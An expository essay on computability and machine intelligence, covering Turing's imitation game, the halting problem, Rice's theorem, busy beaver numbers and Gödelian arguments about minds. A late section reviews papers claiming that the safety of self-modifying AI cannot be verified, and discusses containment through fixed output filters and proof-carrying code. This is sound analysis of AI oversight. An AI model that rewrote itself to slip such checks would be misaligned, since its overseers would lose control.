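# Speed, design and the limits of computation in machine intelligence

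## The question and the concepts it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines, in practice computer programs, that behave intelligently. Since the 1940s, computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed about what prevents such machines from matching the full range of human mental abilities. Some hold that the machines lack only the right programs and enough computing power. Others hold that some tasks are impossible for any computer, however fast, or that a computer could perform every task and still understand nothing. Their arguments draw on mathematical logic, the study of how long calculations take, and the philosophy of mind.

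John McCarthy, one of the four researchers who named the field in a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, took the optimistic view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that programs lacked mechanisms. He suspected that people differ from each other mostly in speed and memory, but thought that computers have plenty of both and can do only what their designers understand well enough to program. Psychologists can learn something about a child's general ability from how long a string of digits the child can repeat back, but the same test is uninformative for a computer.

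McCarthy concluded from this that if people beat computers at a task, or computers match people only by using a great deal of computation, then programmers have not yet understood the mechanisms the task needs. His opponents dispute that this is the only possible explanation. He called the thirty-year figure his own opinion and gave no measurement to support it.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded the theory of computing, had come to a similar position more than fifty years before. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss. He asked instead how a machine would do in an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would guess right no more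 than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. He thought extra speed was probably unnecessary, since the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The main difficulty was writing the program. He estimated that about sixty people, each working at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. He preferred to look for a way to teach a simpler program.

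At least one machine has since done better than Turing forecast. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Comment in *Nature*, argues that the answer to Turing's question now looks like yes. One reason, given in an extract on the news site Briefly, is that judges in a March 2025 test took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. (A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.) This result answers the question only for people who accept the game as a test, and some of Turing's critics did not.

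### Turing's nine objections

Turing collected nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine and answered each.

| Objection | The claim | Turing's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives only to humans | This restricts God, who could give a soul to an elephant or a machine |
| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist | People who feel this need consolation more than refutation |
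| Mathematical | Theorems of logic prove that every such machine must fail on some questions | Nobody has proved that the human intellect escapes such limits |
| Consciousness | A machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything does not equal a brain | By that standard nobody could know that another person thinks |
| Various disabilities | No machine will ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or learn from experience | People generalise from the small, single-purpose machines they have seen |
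| Lady Lovelace's | A computer can do only what we know how to order it to do | Machines often surprise their programmers, and a machine might learn |
| Continuity of the nervous system | Nerves vary smoothly, while a digital computer moves in jumps | The computer can give answers of the right sort, and the interrogator could not tell |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance, so people are not machines | People may lack rules of conduct and still obey laws of nature |
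| Extrasensory perception | A telepathic person would outguess the machine | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

The objections Turing considers are very unequal. He gives the one from telepathy more respect than it would get today because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Ada Lovelace's remark, from 1842, was about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished, and Turing thought she had claimed no more than her evidence allowed. He also thought that several claims about what machines could never do were the objection from consciousness in disguise. If a critic is shown how a machine could do one of these things, the critic answers that the method is mechanical and therefore rather base.

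Turing answered the argument from informality with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from the replies what it would do next. If people cannot find the laws behind a program that small, their failure to find laws behind human behaviour is poor evidence that none exist.

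Only the mathematical objection rests on theorems. Judging it, and seeing what speed has to do with it, takes some definitions.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and universal machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that somebody could carry out mechanically. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions: the instructions are exact and finite in number; following them without error gives the result after a finite number of steps; a person could do the work with only paper and pencil; and the work requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four, but the instruction "Think of a good first line for a sonnet" fails the last.

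In 1936 Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table lists what to write, where to move and which state to enter. The following table defines a complete machine with a single working state. It adds one to a binary number, starting from the rightmost digit.

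| Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Move one square left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| blank | 1 | Stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last 1 to 0, changes the next 1 to 0, changes the 0 beyond it to 1, and stops. After three steps, the tape holds 1100, which is twelve.

That machine does only one job. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other machine whose table is written on its tape. If the tape contains the three rows above followed by 1011, the universal machine produces 1100. A modern computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite.

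The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone can compute by following exact steps. The American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed an equivalent claim, using very different definitions. Church's and Turing's definitions cover exactly the same functions (rules that give one output for each input), and every later attempt at a definition has covered the same ones. This agreement supports the thesis but doesn't prove it, because the definitions could all share one mistake. Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

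In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate by rote, and the Turing machine is a model of that person. Turing later wrote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". If the Church-Turing thesis is true, a clerk following rules can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Anyone who thinks that minds outdo machines therefore has to attribute the advantage to something other than following rules.

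### Slow and fast machines

If a clerk works through the adding table at one step a second and a chip does so at a billion steps a second, the clerk needs three seconds and the chip three billionths of a second, but both finish with 1100. More generally, a slow universal machine S can compute any function that a fast universal machine F computes, by imitating F from a description of it. F reaches its answer in a finite number of steps, and S can imitate each step in a finite number of its own, so S eventually reaches the same answer. By the same argument, F can compute any function that S computes. The two machines therefore compute the same functions and differ only in time, memory and program. That is why Turing could restate his whole question as whether one computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program, could play the imitation game well.

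In an extreme case, a builder known as Sammyuri got a small language model running inside the video game Minecraft, on a computer made of 439 million of the game's blocks, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Famed gamer creates working 5 million parameter ChatGPT AI model in Minecraft*. A reply takes about two hours on server software that runs the game some 40,000 times faster than usual, according to GamesRadar's *Minecraft community stunned as mythical player vanishes for 3 years*. At the game's normal pace it would take about nine years, but it would be the same reply that a laptop doing the same arithmetic would give.

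The model has 5,087,280 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sammyuri trained it in Python, outside the game. McCarthy's remark about the old computers doesn't account for cases like this, where a machine can be fast enough to run a program but far too slow to discover it.

The equivalence also assumes enough memory and time. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, so without more storage it could not have run a program that needed a billion, however much time it had. Time also matters when a machine has to respond in conversation or in traffic, where an answer that arrives nine years late is useless.

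### Exact procedures and physical processes

The Church–Turing thesis concerns procedures that a person could follow. Writers often attach its name to a much stronger claim, that no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can. The philosopher John Searle inferred from "Church's thesis" that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church and Turing's arguments are about rote calculation and do not support such claims. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) also separates a mathematical thesis from a physical one, and defends a modest version of the physical one.

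Some imaginary machines would break the stronger claim. A Turing machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. It could then report whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. Speed changes what this machine can compute, but only because the speed grows without limit, so a computer a trillion times faster than today's would not gain this ability.

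It is an open question whether real physics permits anything similar. The mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate to every desired accuracy. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. To support scepticism about machine intelligence, such a process would also have to occur in the brain, and thinking would have to depend on it.

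### Problems, instances and worst cases

In the theory of computation, a problem is a class of questions, and each question in the class is an instance of the problem. For example, one problem is to determine whether a polynomial equation in several unknowns has a whole-number solution, and one instance is whether x² + y² = 25 has such a solution (it does, with x = 3 and y = 4). Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm correctly answers every instance of this problem, so they call it undecidable. No single equation can be undecidable in this sense, because any one yes-or-no question is answered correctly either by a program that prints "yes" or by a program that prints "no", even if nobody knows which.

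Results about time need similar care, because most of them describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. One example is the problem of deciding whether the letters in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Each added letter doubles the number of choices to try, so thirty letters give more than a billion. Yet a formula that only joins a thousand letters with "and" can be solved immediately by making them all true. McCarthy observed that people often solve instances of such problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, although they cannot solve them quickly in general either. He thought that success, for both people and programs, depended on properties of problems and methods that nobody had yet identified.

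### Four meanings of "impossible for a machine"

Someone who calls a task impossible for a machine may mean that no algorithm exists for it, which only a mathematical proof can establish. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, treats AI as the study of how far cognition is computable, and notes that there is no generally accepted proof that any part of cognition is uncomputable. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical obstacle to AI, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will succeed. Theorems about undecidability must also be applied to people. Some argue that mathematicians solve problems in undecidable domains all the time, and McCarthy replied that mathematicians cannot guarantee to solve arbitrary ones.

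A different objection is that algorithms for the task exist but all take too long. Proving this requires showing how running time grows with input size, for the instances that matter in practice as well as the worst ones. If people still manage the task, they may be meeting easier instances, settling for approximate answers or using a better method, and a program might do the same. The alternative is that brains exploit some physics beyond the Turing machine, which would need separate evidence.

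The critics who told Turing that no machine would have a sense of humour meant that nobody could program such an ability and no program could learn it. No theorem covers this claim, so the evidence is the record of attempts, which dates quickly. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, but language models now learn mostly from text. Here too, people may fail to meet the demand themselves. When critics said that machines never do anything really new, Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

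A critic can also grant the machine every behaviour and still deny that it understands. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and Searle's Chinese room argument is the best-known later objection of this kind. No performance can answer this objection, so the test results that Chen and colleagues cite do not affect it. Answering it requires an argument about what understanding consists of. Turing argued that the objection applies to people as well, since strictly the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. People get round the difficulty, he wrote, by "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

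## Problems that no algorithm can solve

A program that counts down from ten until it reaches zero will stop, but one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero will run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. It is the standard example of an undecidable problem, and the argument that it is undecidable goes back to Turing's 1936 paper.

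Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. A solution would have to give the right answer after a finite time in both cases.

### Why no halting tester exists

Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting tester, H. Given the text of any program P and any input x, H always finishes. It prints "halts" if P stops on x and "loops" if P runs forever. Since a program is a piece of text, one program can serve as the input of another, or of itself. Using H, a programmer could then write a program D that works as follows:

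1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
4. If H prints "loops", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, H must print a verdict on that run in step 2. If the verdict is "halts", D goes into its loop, and if the verdict is "loops", D stops. The verdict is false in both cases, but H was supposed to be right about every program, so H cannot exist.

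The proof assumes only that H is an algorithm that always finishes and is always right. It sets no limit on how many steps H takes or how much memory it uses. On a computer a trillion times faster, H would still give the wrong answer about D. The proof also holds whether a person wrote H line by line or training on examples produced it, as long as H is a program.

The proof requires a machine whose memory can grow without limit. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input has only finitely many configurations, so it either stops or returns to an earlier configuration and repeats forever. A larger computer could therefore decide whether it halts by watching for a stop or a repeated configuration. But the Manchester computer's 165,000 binary digits have 2 to the power 165,000 possible arrangements, a number nearly 50,000 digits long, so this method is hopelessly slow.

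### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that this limit applies to far more than halting. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

| Question about an arbitrary program | Does Rice's theorem apply? |
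| --- | --- |
| Does it return 0 for every input? | Yes |
| Does it always give the same output as a certain payroll program? | Yes |
| Is there an input for which it returns a password? | Yes |
| Is its text longer than 100 lines? | No, because this is about the text, and anyone can count the lines |
| Does it stop within a million steps on the input 5? | No, because anyone can run it for a million steps and look |

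The proof shows that a test for any such property could be used to test whether a program halts. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm could always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and returns 0 if that run finishes. Q returns 0 for every input if P stops on x, and otherwise returns nothing. Running the algorithm on Q would therefore determine whether P stops on x, which no algorithm can do in general.

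### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a single algorithm that is right about every program. They allow one that is right about nearly every program anyone has a use for and prints "don't know" for the rest.

The halting proof does supply a troublesome program for each proposed tester, namely the D built from that tester. But D defeats only that one. A programmer who knows what D does can add a line to H that handles D correctly, and the improved tester then has a different troublesome program of its own. At no stage does the construction produce a program that every machine must get wrong, let alone one that a person can settle and no machine can. (Someone who knows that H never errs can work out what D does, and some philosophers have built an argument for the superiority of minds on the similar reasoning in Gödel's theorem.)

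### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver numbers, which show where the difficulty starts. The nth busy beaver number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n working states can take before stopping, if it uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and starts on a tape full of 0s. Machines that run forever are excluded. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

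Anyone who knew S(n) could run any n-state machine on a blank tape for S(n) steps to find out whether it ever halts. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is also undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. This does not imply that any particular value of S(n) is impossible to determine.

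Experts have nonetheless been too pessimistic about proving particular values. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that S(5) equals that number. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They were members of an online collaboration whose contributors mostly had no academic affiliation.

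There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The proof leaves out redundant ones, which reduces the number to 181,385,789, and establishes whether each of these stops. Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked every step. The machines that stop were easy to settle because a modern computer runs 47 million steps quickly. For those that never stop, Blanchard and colleagues wrote "deciders", algorithms that each recognise one family of such machines. Most deciders work by finding a set of configurations that includes all those the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it.

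The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved, and each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then falls into a repeating pattern. A computer running a billion steps a second would take about 10³⁵ years to reach that pattern, so extra speed alone would not have shown that the machine never stops.

### Six states

The six-state value is still unknown, but it is enormous. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best lower bound is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, set in June 2025 by a contributor known as mxdys. Here 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10 to the power (10 to the power 10). The rightmost part of the bound is a tower of a little more than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Even the 2022 record, a single tower about fifteen tens high, has more decimal digits than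 the universe has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

The main obstacle, however, is machines like Antihydra, which the busy beaver community singled out in June 2024. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for it, which amount to a game with two numbers, a counter a that starts at 0 and a value b that starts at 4.

- If b is even, add 2 to a, and replace b by one and a half times b, plus 2.
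- If b is odd and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a, and replace b by one and a half times b, plus 1½.
- If b is odd and a is 0, stop.

The value b runs through 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, 86, 131, 198 and so on, while the counter a runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. Antihydra stops only if odd values of b occur so often that the counter runs out. If odd and even values occurred as randomly as coin flips, the counter would tend to rise. For this kind of reason the community expects Antihydra to run forever, but nobody has proved it. The rules resemble those of the Collatz problem, in which one halves each even number, and triples each odd number and adds one. Mathematicians have failed to solve that problem for decades.

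People and AI systems now work on this frontier together. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system around the company's Gemini language model. It runs a machine, looks for repeating patterns on the tape, guesses rules that summarise many steps at once, and proves them in Lean. For eleven six-state machines with no documented analysis, it reduced the halting question to one of arithmetic, as others had done for Antihydra, but did not settle whether any of them halts. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 unsettled six-state machines, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones, and noted that AI had helped more in this work than in the five-state proof.

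### Machines that set theory cannot settle

The usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to settle whether some machines stop. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a formal system sufficient for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A Turing machine can generate every proof in ZF and stop if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel proved that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. It also cannot prove the value of S(n), where n is the number of states in the machine, because that value would settle whether the machine stops.

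The machine can be surprisingly small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the record from May 2016, when Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson produced a machine with 7,910 states. The record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, then fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Claude helped to formalise the last three results for mechanical checking. Since the proof of S(5) needs nothing beyond ZF, the first busy beaver number that ZF cannot determine is between the sixth and the 215th. Aaronson has conjectured that it is no later than the twentieth.

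Neither a program that searches for proofs in ZF nor a mathematician who reasons only from ZF can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. Either could prove it easily by adopting stronger axioms, but would then need some reason to trust them. There would also be a larger machine that runs forever, which the new axioms could not prove.

### The inference to superhuman AI

In September 2026 the news site RBC-Ukraine, relaying an article from Futura, reported that mathematics rules out an all-powerful digital mind. According to the report, the halting problem refutes the idea, which it associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that machines teaching themselves will eventually solve every problem. The report concludes that more computing power produces faster tools but not an omniscient mind.

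A mind that is a program cannot be omniscient. This has little bearing on whether machines can surpass people, because surpassing people doesn't require solving every problem. A program that correctly determined whether each six-state Turing machine halts, except Antihydra, would surpass anyone alive on halting problems without contradicting Turing's theorem.

People cannot always tell whether a program will stop either. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742. Turing's theorem also applies to people if their reasoning is a kind of computation, and conjectures that stay open this long are no evidence that it is anything more.

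Some writers call intelligence uncomputable without offering a proof. In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis ranked AI systems by what they can learn, from thermostats up to imagined machines that are creative or self-aware. They found no working machine on the top two levels and, from that alone, drew the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable.

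### Certifying general intelligence

A more careful use of undecidability concerns what anyone can check about an AI system. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether an algorithm could certify artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with something like human breadth. He first defines the term exactly, so that whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A system that qualifies may no longer do so if the mix of tasks changes slightly.

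Defined this way, general intelligence is a property of a system's behaviour. Majumdar assumes that some systems within the budget have it and others lack it, and that systems and tasks have finite descriptions which a computer can simulate. He applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it is generally intelligent from its description. A system cannot do this for itself either. Majumdar infers that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are ill-posed if they depend on such a check.

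Rice's theorem does not by itself show that certifying Majumdar's agents is undecidable. The theorem covers all programs, including those that never finish, and its proof uses a program like Q above, which runs another program for however long it takes. Q might therefore exceed the fixed budget that Majumdar's agents must stay within. If there are finitely many tasks and each ends within the budget, a certifier can run the agent on all of them, through every possible outcome of any random choices, and compute its score. This could take extremely long, but the problem is decidable. Proving undecidability would require infinitely many tasks, or tasks without a time limit, and an argument that encodes a halting question in agents that obey the budget.

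Even with a complete proof, the result would rule out only a certifier that is always right and always reaches a verdict. A self-improving system could use a certifier that never approves a bad successor but sometimes rejects a good one. It could also rely on tests that give a probable answer, as people do when they examine each other.

### Verifying alignment

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a similar argument about alignment, which he treats as the requirement that a system's behaviour stay within limits set by people. He assumes that a genuine AGI can carry out any computation and freely rewrite its own program. Since safety is a property of behaviour, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can separate safe programs from unsafe ones in every case.

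Gumbau Mezquita grants that, because real hardware is finite, exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed system is safe, though the search may be impossibly long. But he argues that a guarantee has to cover whatever configuration the system turns itself into next, and that no general algorithm can decide whether a given safety condition holds across all finite configurations. He also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. He thinks a second AGI could not solve this by supervising the first, because the supervisor would be just as hard to verify.

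From this he concludes that lasting safety certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he calls narrow. He does not claim that self-modifying systems are unsafe. His conclusion depends heavily on equating generality with unrestricted self-modification. People are the usual example of general intelligence, and they cannot rewrite their own brains at will.

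The theorem is also about arbitrary systems, while engineers can choose which systems to build. Suppose a system may rewrite any part of itself except a short final routine, which blocks every output on a forbidden list. Each rewrite can change what the system computes, but one proof about the final routine shows that the system will never produce a forbidden output. Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar containment methods, including "proof-carrying code", where a program comes with a proof that it is safe. He regards them as sacrifices because each gives up some freedom to self-modify, some speed of checking or some exactness in the guarantee. That seems fair, but in return engineers get a guarantee that holds even as the system keeps changing.

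A programmer who writes a program and its proof together has a much easier task than a verifier who must judge an arbitrary program. The programmer can avoid designs that are too hard to prove things about, and checking a finished proof is mechanical. The five-state busy beaver proof relied on this. Its deciders are programs, and Coq checked proofs that their results are correct, although Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying such programs.

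Proofs of this kind need an exact statement of what the program must do. For example, if a decider reports that a machine never stops, the machine must never stop. "Never send data to this address" can also be made exact, given a precise description of the computer and its network connections. But there is no agreed formal statement of what it would mean for an AI system to act as people intend. Until there is one, there is nothing definite for a universal verifier to check or for a proof about a single system to establish.

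## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outdo machines

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for elementary arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truth. His proof shows how to write down such a truth, and a person who follows the proof seems able to see that the sentence is true. Several philosophers and scientists have concluded that human minds can do something that no machine can. Their argument is the most developed form of the mathematical objection on Turing's list.

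### The unprovable sentence

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any system F whose proofs a program can check and whose axioms suffice for elementary arithmetic. If F is consistent, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, usually called G(F), that F cannot prove.

1. He gave every formula and every proof a number. For example, if the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2, the formula 0 = 0 can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90.
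2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can also check whether a number y encodes a proof of the formula with number x. Gödel showed how to express this relation between x and y in the language of arithmetic.
3. He then wrote a formula A(x) that means "no number encodes a proof of the sentence that results from putting x in place of the variable in formula number x". This formula has a number too, which we can call a.
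4. Finally, he put a in place of the variable in A. The result, A(a), is G(F). It is about the sentence that results from putting a into formula number a, and that sentence is A(a) itself. So G(F) is true exactly when F has no proof of G(F).

Suppose F had a proof of G(F). Some number would encode that proof, and F could confirm this by calculation and so prove the negation of G(F). F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. Showing that F also cannot prove the negation of G(F) takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, but the argument about minds does not depend on that half of the theorem, as the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) pointed out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*.

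The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove the sentence "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G(F), which is impossible for a consistent system. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and most of the dispute about minds and machines is about the condition "if F is consistent".

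### Lucas's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. It has six steps.

1. Any machine that does arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system F, and the sentences it can produce as true are the ones that F can prove.
2. A machine that is an adequate model of a human mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
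3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A human mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Step 1 allows for machines that choose at random, as long as they choose only among options that the rules permit. Lucas thought that a machine might do better than people in nearly every respect and still differ from them at this one point. In a later defence, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), he called his argument a schema because each proposed machine needs its own refutation. He described his case for step 6 as "hand-waving".

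### Adding the missing sentence

An engineer who learns that a machine cannot produce G(F) can add it to the machine's axioms. Like a patched halting tester, the improved machine then fails on a new case, so a critic can start again. Turing thought the critic's success was unimportant because it was a "petty triumph" over one machine, and some other machine would have got the answer right. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify a single machine that does everything the mind does. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a machine and he then looks for the sentence it cannot produce.

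The engineer can also add a rule that generates the missing sentence, then the missing sentence of the enlarged system, and so on without end. The system with all those sentences still has a missing sentence of its own, which a further rule can supply. Mathematicians use transfinite ordinals to number such steps beyond infinity. Turing proved in 1939, as Feferman recounts, that someone who starts from the usual axioms of arithmetic and follows a suitable series of these steps can prove every true sentence of the form "this computation never stops". However, no algorithm fixed in advance can carry out the whole procedure.

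The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested that minds might also reach a point where they fail to see how to continue. Lucas answered that Hofstadter had assumed what he needed to show, namely that minds have the limits of machines. In any case, the mind only has to go one step beyond whatever machine its opponent names. That step is easy to write down, but it leads to a truth only if the named machine is consistent, and the person taking it must know this.

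### Knowing that a machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 4 in 1960. Given a machine with formal system F, Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The machine can prove that conditional sentence too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person would also have to know that F is consistent, and they are unlikely to know this if F is as complicated as a brain.

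Lucas accepted that there is no absolute proof of consistency. But he argued that a mind can step outside a system and give informal reasons for thinking it consistent, and that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the natural reply that people might have to assume this and still be wrong. A machine could also assume that its rules are consistent without listing the assumption among its proved results, which would put it in the same position as the person.

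Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that nobody can write down G(F) without understanding the machine's program in detail. If the human mind has a program, it may be too complex for any human to comprehend. People could then be machines that cannot find out which machines they are. Lucas replied that other mathematicians could help, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later added that computers could too. Such help would probably be enough to write G(F), because constructing it from a program is mechanical, but it would be much less useful for determining whether F is consistent. The engineers who build a large language model have its complete program and parameters, but they cannot tell by inspecting them which of the model's mathematical answers will be true.

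In 1962, C. H. Whiteley wrote a similar sentence about a person: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he does not, it is a truth he cannot consistently state. His readers can assert it without contradiction, but nobody infers from this that they have a different kind of mind from his.

### Machines that make mistakes

Putnam also suggested to Lucas, in conversation, that people may be inconsistent machines, which would make step 2 false. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G(F), so Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct the contradictions they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement. He thought Gödel's theorem would still apply to a machine that corrected its mistakes.

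Turing had taken a different view in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that a machine that has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, but that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. A simple program shows this. When asked whether a computation ever stops, the program immediately answers "never" and then runs the computation. If the computation stops, the program changes its answer. Its answer is therefore correct from the start for any computation that runs forever, and eventually correct for any other.

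This program is eventually right about every computation, including the one that searches F for a contradiction. It does not solve the halting problem, because nobody can tell whether an answer of "never" is final. Gödel's theorem does not apply to its final answers, because the theorem covers only systems whose accepted sentences a program can list, and no program can list the computations for which this one will never change its answer. Its first answers are blind guesses, unlike a mathematician's, but a program with good reasons for its first answers could fall outside the theorem in the same way.

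Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1998 that Gödelian arguments switch between exact and loose senses of their key words. In Gödel's theorem, "consistent" and "prove" refer to a fixed set of axioms and rules. A person changes their mind, makes mistakes and learns new methods, so it is unclear which set of sentences the theorem should be about. Lucas's step 2 sounds plausible if "consistent" means something like "generally sensible", but step 3 requires the exact meaning.

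### Penrose's first argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He applied it to mathematicians as a community, who convince each other by steps that anyone can eventually see to be right. Penrose thought that if they all relied on one algorithm, they could come to understand it and see that it is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They would then see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot prove it. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he concluded more carefully that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound.

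The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepted that if a sound system F captures human reasoning, then by Gödel's theorem people should be unable to see that F is sound. He found this harmless, because there was never much reason to expect that they could. Penrose thought they could because F would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians would not rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain, so nobody could judge them by inspection.

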